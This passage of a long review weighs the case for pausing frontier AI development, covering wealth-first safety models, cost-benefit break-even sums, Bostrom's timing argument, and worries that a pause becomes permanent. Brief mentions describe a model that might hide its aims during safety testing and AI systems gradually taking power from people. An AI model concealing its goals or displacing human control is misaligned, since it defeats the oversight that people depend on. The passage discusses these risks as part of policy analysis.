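Plan A may be harder to achieve politically than economically. Semafor wrote that the plan reads "a bit like a fairy tale", because in it world leaders suddenly put aside self-interest. Mowshowitz reports that two critics think no deal is possible, since China won't agree to stay behind and the United States will insist on staying ahead. Under the plan, the United States keeps its lead in compute throughout. Kokotajlo himself thinks the least likely element is probably the requirement that companies publish nearly everything about how they train their models.

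Prosperity could help such an agreement last. *Plan A by AI 2040* expects Plan S to be less politically stable because the economy would grow much more slowly, while a large dividend would give voters a reason to support Plan A. But Plan A limits robots only from 2032, which may be too late, since the review expects a large shock to jobs around 2031 if governments don't regulate. It also expects American politics to split, with Democrats demanding strict limits to protect jobs and Republicans demanding looser ones to create wealth.

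### Does wealth bring safety?

Some people want prosperity before superintelligence for its own sake, while others think it would make superintelligence safer. The best-known argument that it would, from economists Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, is that richer societies choose to spend more on survival.

As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives, just as a second car adds less than the first. Staying alive also becomes more valuable to them, because they have a better life to lose. At some point they would rather spend an extra dollar on reducing the risk of disaster than on more consumption.

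*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes the result as an "existential risk Kuznets curve". The name comes from Simon Kuznets, who suggested that inequality first rises and then falls as a country develops. In the same way, risk would rise while an economy grew and adopted dangerous technology, then fall as people paid for more protection. A simplified version of the yearly risk is

*m* × *C*^*a* / *H*^*b*

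where *C* is consumption, *H* is spending on safety and *m* is a constant. The exponents *a* and *b* show how strongly growth raises the risk and safety spending lowers it.

Suppose both exponents are 1. An economy of 100 units that spends 1% on safety has a risk of 99*m*. If the economy becomes four times as large and still spends 1% on safety, the risk stays the same. If the larger economy spends 10% instead, consumption is 360, safety spending is 40, and the risk falls to 9*m*, a reduction of about 91%. The larger share spent on safety protects people, and wealth helps only by making them willing to spend it.

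This can even be an argument for faster growth. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that in Aschenbrenner's 2020 version of the model, a larger economy faces more danger each year, but faster growth shortens the time before people become rich enough to prioritize safety. For example, ten years at a 1% annual risk give a 9.6% chance of disaster. Cutting this to four years through faster growth would lower the chance to 7.8% if the annual risk doubled, but raise it to 11.5% if the annual risk tripled.

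The argument therefore supports a pause only if people keep getting richer while the danger stays roughly level. A good wealth-first pause would meet this condition, because incomes would rise as existing AI spread and nobody would risk training a stronger model. A pause that stopped most growth would delay heavy spending on safety, and people would face any danger from existing models in the meantime.

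People also have to recognise the danger, and countries and companies have to coordinate. Competing AI labs may underspend on safety because they fear their rivals, and making all of them richer wouldn't remove that fear. Safety spending has to work too. *The Economics of p(doom)* points out that disaster can strike at any time before the risk reaches zero, so a society may not survive long enough to reach the safe part of the curve. If developers fixed the values of a powerful AI before anyone understood how growth raised the risk, the AI might never put enough resources into safety. The paper's own calculations use more cautious assumptions about how growth raises the risk, one of which is that the risk rises by the same amount each time consumption grows by a given percentage. The results still point to a serious existential risk.

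Another difficulty is that people whose wealth comes from AI might have large dividends but little influence, and so want more safety but be unable to get it. In the model, people decide how much to spend on safety, but in Plan A few of them work by the late 2030s. Kokotajlo worries that in a world without jobs, governments would have less reason to care about citizens who are "just mouths to feed". *The Economics of p(doom)* raises the related possibility that people gradually lose power to AI without a sudden catastrophe.

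### Who gets the wealth

Prosperity could also come to the United States much earlier than elsewhere. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) asks whether AI could cause a second Great Divergence, like the first, in which industrial countries pulled far ahead of the rest of the world. Mali's income per person was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today.

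Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) models how this could happen again. In the philanthropic funder's model, an economy consists of many tasks, each done by a person or a machine:

*Y* = (*M* / *f*)^*f* × (*N* / (1 − *f*))^(1 − *f*)

*Y* is output, *M* is the stock of machines, *N* is the number of workers, and *f* is the share of tasks that machines do. Growth speeds up as *f* rises, because an economy can add machines much faster than people. In the central case, rich countries automate over 15 years, and a fully automated economy grows 18% a year. Poor countries follow the same path ten years later.

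The lag comes partly from wages. If a robot costs $50,000 a year, a company in Seattle saves money by using it to replace a worker who costs $65,000. A company in Lilongwe, Malawi, would lose $48,000 by replacing one who costs $2,000. In the model, the lag equals the time machines take to halve in cost, multiplied by the number of halvings needed before automation is as worthwhile in a poor country as in a rich one. If machines are a tenth as worthwhile in the poor country and their cost halves every three years, the lag is about ten years. Poor countries also have less reliable electricity, pay higher interest rates, and have fewer of the office jobs that AI can do first.

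A lag of ten years matters much more when growth is fast. An economy ten years ahead is about 22% richer at 2% growth, but more than five times as rich at 18%. Coefficient Giving finds that after 25 years, average income in low- and middle-income countries outside China would be about a fifth of what it would have been with no lag. It values each year cut from these countries' lag at $42.6 trillion, more than a third of annual world output. These modelled results assume that robots can do most physical work. If they can't, poor countries could specialise in that work, and the gap would be much smaller.

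The study doesn't examine a pause, but its model suggests that the effect of one would also depend on the level of AI. A pause before rich countries had automated much of their work could give poor countries time to catch up. If it shortened the lag between them from ten years to five, later growth of 18% a year would leave rich countries about 2.3 times as rich as poor ones, instead of 5.2 times. Poor countries would catch up only if they kept adopting AI during the pause, and everyone would wait longer for the later growth.

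Plan A would pause AI development at a capability level where rich countries are already growing extremely fast. At 85% annual growth, a country only three years behind the leader would have less than a sixth of the leader's income. Such a pause might make most Americans rich before superintelligence, but not most people in the world.

Adding a ten-year lag for poor countries to the invented dates at the start moves their prosperity from 2034 to 2044 if AI development continues at full speed. With *k* at 0.25 and no overhang, a pause would have to last almost 19 years for poor countries to reach prosperity before superintelligence, compared with a little over five years for rich countries.

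Coefficient Giving considers scenarios in which the gap later closes because poor countries can copy new ideas freely, or lasts because growth stays high everywhere. If superintelligence arrived while the gap was still wide, the leading countries might be able to make their advantage permanent.

Governments could share the money instead of waiting for poor countries to automate. In Plan A, they eventually pay a dividend to everyone in the world, but foreigners get less than Americans. Kokotajlo says this is a prediction, and that he would want the payments to become equal in the long run. Alexander calls sharing the benefits with other countries "a nice gesture" that isn't strictly necessary, because those countries couldn't do much with AI on their own. For the same reason, they would have little power to make the United States or China keep paying.

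## Whether the side effects count against a pause

If a pause delays a cure, some patients will die before it arrives. Supporters of a pause want to prevent a catastrophe, and they foresee this side effect but don't intend it. Such a side effect may count against a pause without being enough to rule one out, and people who argue about pausing often confuse the two.

### Three views of an unintended cost

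In cost–benefit reasoning, intentions don't matter. The death of a patient whose treatment came too late counts as much as the death of someone killed by a rogue AI system. Every harmful side effect is therefore a reason against a pause, but such reasons are sufficient only if the expected harms of pausing exceed the expected benefits.

Intentions do matter under the doctrine of double effect, which philosophers usually trace to the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas. A person may do something with a foreseen bad effect if four conditions hold:

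- The act is not wrong in itself.
- The person intends only the good effect.
- The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
- The good effect is important enough to justify the bad one.

The usual example is a doctor who gives a dying patient strong painkillers, knowing that they may shorten the patient's life.

A pause for safety research resembles the doctor's case. Its supporters intend the extra safety, and they don't use the delay of cures to achieve it. If the cures arrived on time, the pause would improve safety just as much. A pause meant to protect jobs is harder to defend this way, because it would save jobs by stopping companies from producing more with fewer people.

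Under the doctrine of double effect, the extra safety must still be important enough to justify the deaths and lost income from a pause. The doctrine also doesn't favour a pause over full-speed development, since AI developers don't intend a catastrophe either.

A stricter view is that nobody may pursue benefits by imposing a grave risk on others without their consent. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a family in a taxi at a bridge that has begun to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The passengers would refuse, and a driver who jumped without asking would wrong them even if the car landed safely. On this view, delayed cures are still a reason to end a pause as soon as it is safe to do so, but they can't justify exposing everyone to a grave risk in the meantime.

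People impose small risks on strangers whenever they drive, so anyone who holds this view has to decide when a risk becomes grave. They also have to decide how many people must consent. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, and asks for at least a solid majority of the world's population. The minority would still face a risk they had rejected.

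A patient might reply that a pause does grave harm, because a government that stops a rescuer does more than fail to help. But a government may stop an ambulance from driving through a crowd. Whether AI development is like that ambulance depends on how large the risk is, so even this view requires an estimate of that risk.

### The break-even sum

Let *p*₀ be the risk of catastrophe without a pause and *p*₁ the risk with one. Let *c* be the share of the future's value that people lose through delay. If a catastrophe destroys all of that value, a pause is worthwhile when

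(1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *c*) > 1 − *p*₀

The left side is the chance of avoiding catastrophe with a pause, multiplied by the value that remains after the delay. The right side is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at full speed. Rearranging gives the highest risk at which the pause still breaks even:

*p*₁ = (*p*₀ − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

Suppose delay reduces the future's value by 3%, and the risk of losing all that value is 10% at full speed. A pause must bring the risk below about 7.2% to be worthwhile. If the risk at full speed is only 1%, no reduction is enough, because people would give up 3% of the value to remove a 1% chance of losing it.

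| Risk without a pause | Delay costs 0.5% | Delay costs 3% | Delay costs 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Below 0.5% | No reduction is enough | No reduction is enough |
| 10% | Below 9.5% | Below 7.2% | No reduction is enough |
| 75% | Below 74.9% | Below 74.2% | Below 72.2% |

People who think the risk is 75% should therefore accept almost any pause that reduces it even slightly, while those who think it is 1% should accept only a pause that does very little harm. Much of the disagreement about pausing is a disagreement about *p*₀.

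How much value a delay loses depends on the length of the pause and on how much people care about later years. If they value each year's benefits 3% less than the previous year's, and nearly all the benefits come after the pause, a one-year delay reduces the value of the benefits by about 3% and a five-year delay by about 14%. If the risk at full speed is 10%, the five-year pause couldn't be worthwhile even if it made AI perfectly safe. A one-year pause that cut the risk from 10% to 1.7%, as in one version of Gan's model, would be worthwhile if the delay reduced the value of the benefits by less than about 8.4%.

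### Common mistakes in the comparison

The benefits of full speed are uncertain because a catastrophe could come first. If full speed would bring a treatment that saves 1,000 people, but there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe before it arrives, the treatment saves 900 people on average. Someone who treats benefits such as cures and wealth as certain when comparing them with the uncertain results of a pause is mistakenly assuming that *p*₀ is zero, and under that assumption no pause can be worthwhile.

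Another mistake is to treat a delay as a total loss. If a new source of income that would have lasted 50 years arrives two years late, people lose about 4% of the income. But a delayed cure comes too late for anyone who dies before it arrives.

People also leave out the good side effects. A pause would give schools time to change what they teach, workers time to retrain and legislatures time to write laws. If these benefits were worth 1% of the future's value, they would reduce a 3% loss from delay to 2%. In the 10% case, the pause would then only have to bring the risk below about 8.2%.

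Finally, a compute overhang may make AI more dangerous after a pause, and existing models may do harm during it. Both risks belong in *p*₁, so also subtracting them as side effects would count them twice.

### Bostrom's calculation for people alive today

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to draw attention to the dangers of superintelligence, makes the best-known recent argument for accepting a high risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. His calculation is "person-affecting", meaning it considers only the interests of people who already exist.

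The simplest version compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Bostrom assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 more years on average. Launching increases life expectancy if the risk *x* of killing everyone satisfies

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

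which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. These figures show when average life expectancy would rise, not when a government should accept the risk.

The 97% figure says little about a pause, because a pause isn't a choice never to build superintelligence. Bostrom therefore adds the option of waiting while safety research reduces the risk. Let *m*₀ be the yearly risk of dying before superintelligence, *m*₁ the yearly risk afterwards, and *s* the rate at which safety research reduces the danger. Waiting adds to life expectancy as long as the risk of a launch is above

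(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*s* + *m*₀)

With 40 years left to live, *m*₀ is 2.5%. If safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, this threshold is about 19%. If the risk starts at 20%, people should wait only about eight months. The table gives more of Bostrom's results.

| Share of the risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
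|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the starting risk is high and safety research makes steady but fairly slow progress. Waiting doesn't reduce the risk if the research achieves nothing, and people die in the meantime, whereas quick success soon removes the reason to wait.

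The best date also differs between people. The same formula gives a threshold of about 48% for someone with 10 years left to live and about 13% for someone with 60. Bostrom concludes that old, sick and poor people should generally want an earlier launch than young and comfortable people. A government that gives extra weight to the worst-off would therefore choose a shorter delay.

Discounting the future at 3% a year lengthens the wait from eight months to 2.6 years, because the distant centuries of extra life count for less. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life today, launching immediately is best.

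### When Bostrom would pause

Bostrom does support a short pause, but at a late stage. He expects safety research to speed up once developers have AGI (AI with roughly human-level general ability), because researchers could test the actual system and use it in their work. In his scenarios, research reduces risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months and 25% a year for the next year, then slows.

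In one scenario, AGI is five years away, the risk at launch is 20% today, and safety research removes a tenth of it each year until AGI exists. In that case, developers should wait 3.6 months between reaching AGI and launching it. If they could also choose when to reach AGI, it would be best to reach it immediately and then wait 1.3 years before launching, which is the opposite of pausing frontier training today.

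The result depends heavily on how quickly safety research speeds up, and Bostrom's rates are assumptions. An early pause mostly does better in Gan's model, which makes different assumptions about safety research. If researchers can learn nearly as much from today's models as they would from AGI, Bostrom's argument for hurrying towards AGI is much weaker.

Bostrom also considers letting the launch date depend on safety tests. In a scenario with slower safety research, tests lengthen the average wait from 1.3 years to 3.2 and reduce the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another, tests shorten the wait because developers can launch sooner when the results are good. This supports a pause that ends when AI meets a safety standard over one with a fixed end date. The benefit disappears if developers ignore failed tests.

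### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

People care about more than life expectancy. In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objects that ordinary people also want their children to have happy lives, want the world to continue and want to live in a world they understand. Kulveit compares the analysis to a planner scheduling surgery without asking the patient.

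Bostrom replies that analysing the trade-offs doesn't settle who should decide. He accepts that concern for children is a reason to wait, but adds that many people also have parents who may not live long enough to benefit from a later launch. He claims only that the person-affecting perspective deserves some weight, not that it is correct.

Oliver Habryka, another critic, argues that any earlier generation could have used the same reasoning to gamble humanity's survival on a slim hope of immortality. If one had, there might be nobody alive today. He thinks a policy analysis shouldn't rest on a moral view in which extinction doesn't matter as long as people now alive do well. Bostrom answers that governments already spend far more on their current citizens than on people who might live thousands of years from now. That is true, but most politicians would be horrified by a policy that ended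 the human race after the present generation.

Häggström doubts that people would accept anything like the risks in Bostrom's tables, even for a chance to live for 1,000 years. He accuses Bostrom of using the narrow perspective to deflect criticism, since Bostrom can always say he was only working out its consequences. Kulveit also expects people to quote the paper as a general argument for acceleration, and Bostrom admits this is plausible.

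Other objections concern what the calculation leaves out. It treats death as the worst possible result, but a small group that controlled superintelligence might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Including that possibility would make waiting more attractive. A good chance of slowing ageing without superintelligence would also make waiting more attractive. Bostrom shows that a large fall in ordinary death rates would justify a longer wait, but he doesn't estimate how likely such a fall is.

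### If future generations count in full

Giving future people the same weight as people alive today can reverse the result. If humanity might survive for millions of years, a one-year delay loses a tiny share of the total, so *c* is close to zero. In 2003 Bostrom himself argued from this perspective that reducing extinction risk by one percentage point could justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

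Delay still has a cost on this view, because a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could destroy humanity in the meantime. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs this background danger against the danger of launching superintelligence. If *h* is the yearly risk of extinction from other causes, and superintelligence would remove it, the launch should wait until its own risk has fallen to

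*h* / (*s* + *h*)

Suppose the background risk *h* is 0.1% a year and safety research again removes a tenth of the risk from AI each year. The threshold is then about 0.9%. If the risk from AI starts at 20%, people should wait 29 years, compared with eight months in Bostrom's calculation. If *h* were 0.5% a year, the threshold would be about 4.5%. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational to gamble on a risk of a few percent.

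Matthew Barnett, a critic of proposals to pause AI, thinks the argument from the far future deserves little weight. It relies on several debatable assumptions, including that a civilisation twice as large is twice as good, that replacing everyone alive today would be no great loss, and that a very long delay wouldn't change the values of the people who eventually built that future.

These objections are strongest against delays of thousands or millions of years. A parent who cares about future grandchildren has a reason to want a lower risk even if they accept none of those assumptions.

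### How much risk growth can justify

Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks when people should stop using an AI that makes them richer but might kill them. Suppose they can use it for *T* years before switching it off. Consumption grows at a rate *g* while the AI is on, and there is a yearly risk *δ* of extinction. Expected welfare is

e^(−*δT*) × *u*(*C*₀ × e^(*gT*))

where *C*₀ is consumption today and *u* is how good life is at a given level of consumption. As Markus Academy (2023) summarises it in notes on a talk by Jones, this is the probability of survival multiplied by the utility from consumption.

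People should keep using the AI until a year of life is worth *g*/*δ* times a year's consumption, where *g* is the yearly growth in consumption from AI and *δ* is the yearly risk. In the United States, surveys put a year of life at about six times average yearly consumption. If AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk, people should stop when the ratio reaches 10. If the risk is 2%, the limit is 5, which the ratio already exceeds, so they should never start.

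How long it takes to reach 10 depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called *γ*. When *γ* is 1, each doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount. When it is 2 or 3, the improvements shrink quickly. Working through the formula with 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk gives these results:

| Value of *γ* | Years of AI use | Final consumption compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
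|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2.4% |

The choice of *γ* matters even when the wealth gained is unlimited. With *γ* at 1, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. With *γ* at 2, life today has a score of 6, and no amount of wealth can raise it above 7. People should then accept at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction, or about 14%, in return for infinite consumption. With *γ* at 3, the limit is about 8%.

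Wealth alone is therefore a weak reason to accept the risk from AI if extra consumption soon stops improving people's lives, but longer lives are a stronger reason. Bostrom notes that when Jones assumes that AI also reduces deaths from other causes, the acceptable risk rises greatly, because extra years of life lose their value more slowly than extra consumption does.

Jones's simple model has no option to pause and make AI safer. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, adds that option and assumes 2% yearly growth while AI is off. In one example, AI would raise growth to 30% a year with a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and a six-month pause would cut that risk to either 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause was worthwhile only if extra consumption lost its value fairly slowly and either people discounted the future lightly or the pause cut the risk to 0.9%. The gains reached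 3.27% of the future's value, while the losses were around 0.4%.

Houlden also calculated the best length for a pause when its benefits build up over time. The original results included pauses of 5 and 13 years, which would cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.6% and 0.27% respectively. But in August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code behind the table of best lengths. The code searched for a pause that was better than slightly shorter or longer ones, but didn't check whether a very different length would be better.

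Houlden's new code finds worthwhile pauses that are missing from the original table, so readers shouldn't take the table's zeros as evidence against pausing. The post still contains the original table.

### Would halting AI halt progress?

Supporters of a pause often describe themselves as pro-technology, with AI as an exception. Barnett argues that this position will become harder to defend. If AI can replace human labour, simple growth models predict growth at least ten times as fast as today's, and AI would eventually produce most inventions and most improvements in living standards. Stopping AI would then mean stopping nearly all progress. He compares a pause today to pausing electricity in 1880.

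The comparison is a good argument against a permanent ban but a weaker one against a short pause on frontier training, which is more like letting people build power stations and motors while nobody develops a better generator.

If Barnett is right about growth, a pause will reduce growth more as AI takes over more research. This is a reason to pause early if a pause is necessary, whereas Bostrom would rather pause late.

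Barnett also denies that AI is a unique threat to the world. Farming destroyed the world of many hunter-gatherers through war, slavery and displacement, but humanity went on. He argues that AI systems might similarly live valuable lives even if humans didn't survive. He would still consider violence by AI a terrible tragedy, and he expects people and AI systems to live together peacefully.

This would change the break-even calculation, because a catastrophe would no longer destroy all value. If half the value survived, a pause that reduced value by 3% would have to bring a 10% risk below about 4.1%, instead of 7.2%, to be worthwhile. But nobody knows whether AI systems have experiences, or whether those that defeated humanity would have lives worth living. The hunter-gatherer comparison also offers little comfort to people alive today, since the hunter-gatherers who died gained nothing from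 farming.

### Would a pause ever end?

In 2023 Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would restrict advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date. He had precedents for both brief and lasting restrictions. Scientists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genes from different organisms. But after the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power that became part of a complete phase-out. A halt to nuclear weapons tests began in 1958. The Soviet Union broke it in 1961, but it led to a 1963 treaty that still bans tests above ground.

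Barnett gives reasons specific to AI for expecting a pause to last. If developers have to prove that a model is safe, they may never succeed, since the model might be hiding its aims. Compute would also build up during the pause, and governments might keep extending it for fear that ending it would cause a sudden jump in capability. Bostrom adds that the people in charge may always prefer to wait a little longer.

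The calculation can include the danger that a pause becomes permanent. Suppose a pause reduces the value of the future by 3% and lowers the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 2%. If a permanent pause destroyed all the value of the future, the pause would be worthwhile only if the chance of it becoming permanent were below about 5.3%. If people still had half of that value without superintelligence, the chance could be almost 11%. A fairly small chance of a permanent pause can therefore cancel a large gain in safety when the original risk is 10%, but it matters less when the original risk is much higher.

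Barnett also fears what governments would do to enforce a very long pause. As training became cheaper, they would have to monitor smaller and smaller computers and perhaps restrict the publication of research. A country that broke the agreement could become enormously rich, so he thinks only a world government with the powers of a police state could maintain a pause for more than a few decades.

Critics reply that people would probably give up the pause before they accepted a police state. Governments already control nuclear material without a police state, and the largest data centres are also hard to hide. But the comparison holds only while dangerous training needs a large data centre, so it supports a pause lasting years better than one lasting many decades.

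Barnett argued mainly against an indefinite pause and was uncertain about a brief one. He accepted that a police state might be better than a clearly imminent catastrophe. In 2023 he thought there was little evidence of danger from real AI systems, partly because GPT-4 seemed to understand human morality well. July's attack on Hugging Face weakens that part of his argument.

### Side effects of a badly designed pause

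Bostrom lists other ways a pause, or even a campaign for one, could do harm. If a pause came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. An exemption for national security could move AI work into the military, with more emphasis on weapons and less public oversight. A recession could make people more hostile to one another, and angry campaigning could make careful legislation impossible.

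Some supporters of a pause object that many of these harms come from a failed pause, in which work moves to another country or one side cheats. But governments that attempt a pause can't be sure it will succeed, so the harms of failure count in proportion to their probability. The benefits of a failed campaign for a pause count in the same way, and Bostrom thinks these could include more money for safety research and better preparation for AGI.

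The danger of each side effect depends on who pauses and how. Bostrom finds a pause by the leading developer relatively attractive because it needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, but it could become permanent if it grew out of a political movement against AI. A worldwide ban could close the military loophole, but if governments never lifted it, development could not continue anywhere.

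Bostrom also describes a more limited agreement, in which the United States and China would stop large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest AI centres were idle. An end date wouldn't guarantee that training resumed, as Germany's three-month moratorium showed. But governments would have to decide openly to extend the pause, and patients waiting for treatments could demand to know what another year of research was likely to achieve.
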